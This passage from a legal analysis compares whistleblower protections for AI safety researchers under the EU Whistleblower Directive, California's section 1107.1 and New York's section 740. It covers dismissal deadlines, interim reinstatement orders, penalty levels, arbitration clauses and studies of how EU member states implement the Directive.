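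**Time limits** in Europe can be very short. A German employee normally has three weeks from receiving written notice to challenge a dismissal in court. In Ireland, a dismissed whistleblower has 21 days to ask for interim relief, unless the court allows longer. A dismissed engineer in Munich who waits for the AI Office to respond to a report before seeing a lawyer could easily lose the right to challenge the dismissal.

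Article 23 of the Directive requires member states to penalise companies that retaliate, obstruct reports, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a whistleblower's identity. Member states must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

### California's orders before trial

A retaliation case can take years, and by the end a researcher's knowledge of frontier models may be out of date. Section 1107.1(h) therefore lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order, which could reinstate them or stop the company from cancelling their equity.

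Ordinarily, someone who wants a court order before trial must show that they will probably win and that money could not make up for the harm later. Lost salary usually does not meet the second requirement because a court can award it after trial. Section 1107.1(h) sets a lower standard, under which the court "shall" issue appropriate relief once the employee shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must also consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees, since colleagues who see a whistleblower leave may decide to keep quiet. Judges still have some discretion over what to order, because the relief must be "just and proper".

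A temporary order normally lasts until a court or agency decides the case, unless the court sets an end date. It does not stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated to the retaliation claim.

Under section 1107.1(i), an appeal by the company does not suspend the order. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order that requires someone to act, such as an order to reinstate an employee. Without this rule, a company could keep a researcher out of their job for a year or more just by appealing.

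Engineers who rely on section 1102.5 have similar rights to temporary orders, according to the Institute for Law & AI. New York's section 740 allows injunctions but has no special test for granting them before trial.

### Whether California's penalty deters retaliation

California's penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for other violations by large frontier developers, such as failing to follow a published safety framework.

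The Institute for Law & AI calls the lower penalty of $10,000 "meagre". A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns that much revenue in about ten minutes. The penalty also may not apply in every case, because section 1102.5(f) sets it for violations of section 1102.5. Retaliation against a safety researcher who reported a danger that broke no rule would violate section 1107.1 instead.

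The Institute also gives a counterargument, that a whistleblower's own lawsuit can deter a company through damages and injunctions. Damages for someone who lost $2 million in equity would be 200 times the penalty. But $2 million is only 0.4% of $500 million, and the largest developers earn far more, so a company that badly wanted to silence someone could afford to pay.

An injunction is harder to treat as a business cost, since it could reinstate the whistleblower. A lawsuit also forces managers to hand over messages and answer questions under oath, which a company with something to hide may fear more than the damages. But these consequences all depend on a worker willing to sue a very rich employer. A higher penalty that the state could pursue itself would still be useful, particularly when a whistleblower settles and moves on.

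### Arbitration clauses

Many American employers ask new staff to agree to take any dispute to a private arbitrator. Whether such an agreement can keep a whistleblower out of court depends on the law the claim is brought under.

**In the EU**, it can't, because the Directive's ban on waivers covers arbitration agreements made before a dispute.

In California and New York, an employer can often require an employee who signed an arbitration agreement to arbitrate a retaliation claim. Neither California's section 1107.1 nor New York's section 740 bans these agreements, and a state ban would probably fail because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single them out. Section 740's right to a jury trial does not help an employee who has validly agreed to arbitrate. Congress can make exceptions, and has done so for retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud.

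Another federal exception covers sexual harassment. In November 2026 a federal appeals court relied on it in refusing to send eight former SpaceX employees to arbitration, Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* reports. The employees say SpaceX fired them for complaining about sexually charged social media posts by Elon Musk. The judges split 2 to 1 (Holland 2026, *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX's arbitration clauses*). The ruling would not help an engineer who complained only about biological weapons.

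Workers keep their legal rights in arbitration. The arbitrator should apply the same test for retaliation as a court and, in California, must be able to award the same remedies. The employer must also pay the costs unique to arbitration. A California employee can still ask a court for a temporary order if an award might otherwise be worthless. The worker mainly loses the jury, most rights of appeal, and publicity. For AI safety, the loss of publicity may matter most, since a private hearing could keep evidence of a dangerous model from the public.

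A clause in a contract between a company and its employee does not bind the state, so California's Labor Commissioner can still investigate retaliation, and the Attorney General can still sue over the underlying violation.

### How the EU's protections work in practice

The Directive required the European Commission to publish an evaluation of national whistleblower laws by 17 December 2025, but the Commission had not done so by late November 2026. *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission, reports that national experts meeting in Brussels on 27 November discussed only preliminary findings from the study behind the evaluation.

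The Commission opened the evaluation late, in August 2025, and accepted answers to its questionnaire until 22 April 2026, according to *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026). The evaluation could lead to changes in the Directive, and campaigners worry that the EU's drive to reduce administrative burdens might weaken the Directive.

Independent studies suggest that the rights in Article 21 are much weaker in practice than on paper. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises three of them. The first, *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), found that many national laws repeat the Directive's wording on the burden of proof without ensuring that the burden shifts to employers in practice. Courts rarely reinstate whistleblowers, and compensation is often slow or capped. Penalties range from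 €15 to €1 million, and authorities seldom impose them.

The Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026) announced the results of the second study, which scored all 27 national laws against 20 standards of good practice. The average score was 14.2. Countries did well on defining who is protected and on banning gag orders, but much worse on what happens after retaliation. Half fell short on full compensation, and 44% fell short on interim relief.

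Their worst result was on "duty speech", which means reports that someone makes as part of their job. Only about 15% met the standard. This should concern AI safety staff in particular, because a safety researcher's warnings are often part of the job. The Directive has no exception for such reports, so a company that relied on such an exception in a national court would have a weak argument under EU law, but the researcher might have to contest the point first.

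For the third study, researchers interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers and judges, in six countries. They found that whistleblowers face retaliation quickly but wait a long time for remedies. A whistleblower can also win in court and still lose money, because courts often cap the legal costs they award. In Luxembourg, 60% of respondents felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. Because the study included so few whistleblowers, these percentages could reflect only a handful of people.

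The studies used different methods but agree that implementation is the main weakness. EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, a report by an EU advisory committee based on visits to five countries, found major gaps in practice. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considered no member state fully compliant as of April, and noted that the Commission had taken governments to court for implementing the directive late but not yet for implementing it badly. It also reported concern about a German ruling that limits protection for external reports, which gives an engineer in Munich another reason to get advice before writing to an authority.

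A recent Hungarian case shows how someone can lose protection before a court considers motive. Just Access' *The EU Whistleblower Directive* (2026) describes Bence Szabó, a police cybercrime investigator who suspected that an intelligence agency was using a child-abuse inquiry to get into an opposition party's computer systems. His superiors ignored or dismissed his warnings, so he went public in a video interview in March 2026. His employer fired him before he could resign, and the authorities opened a criminal case against him.

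The timing would ordinarily have suggested retaliation. But Just Access concludes that the Directive did not cover Szabó's subject, which was an abuse of state power rather than a breach of EU law, and that Hungarian law does not protect disclosures to the media. The Directive would cover a breach of the AI Act found by an engineer in Budapest, but the Hungarian statute might not protect the engineer's disclosure to a newspaper, even if it met the conditions in Article 15 of the Directive.
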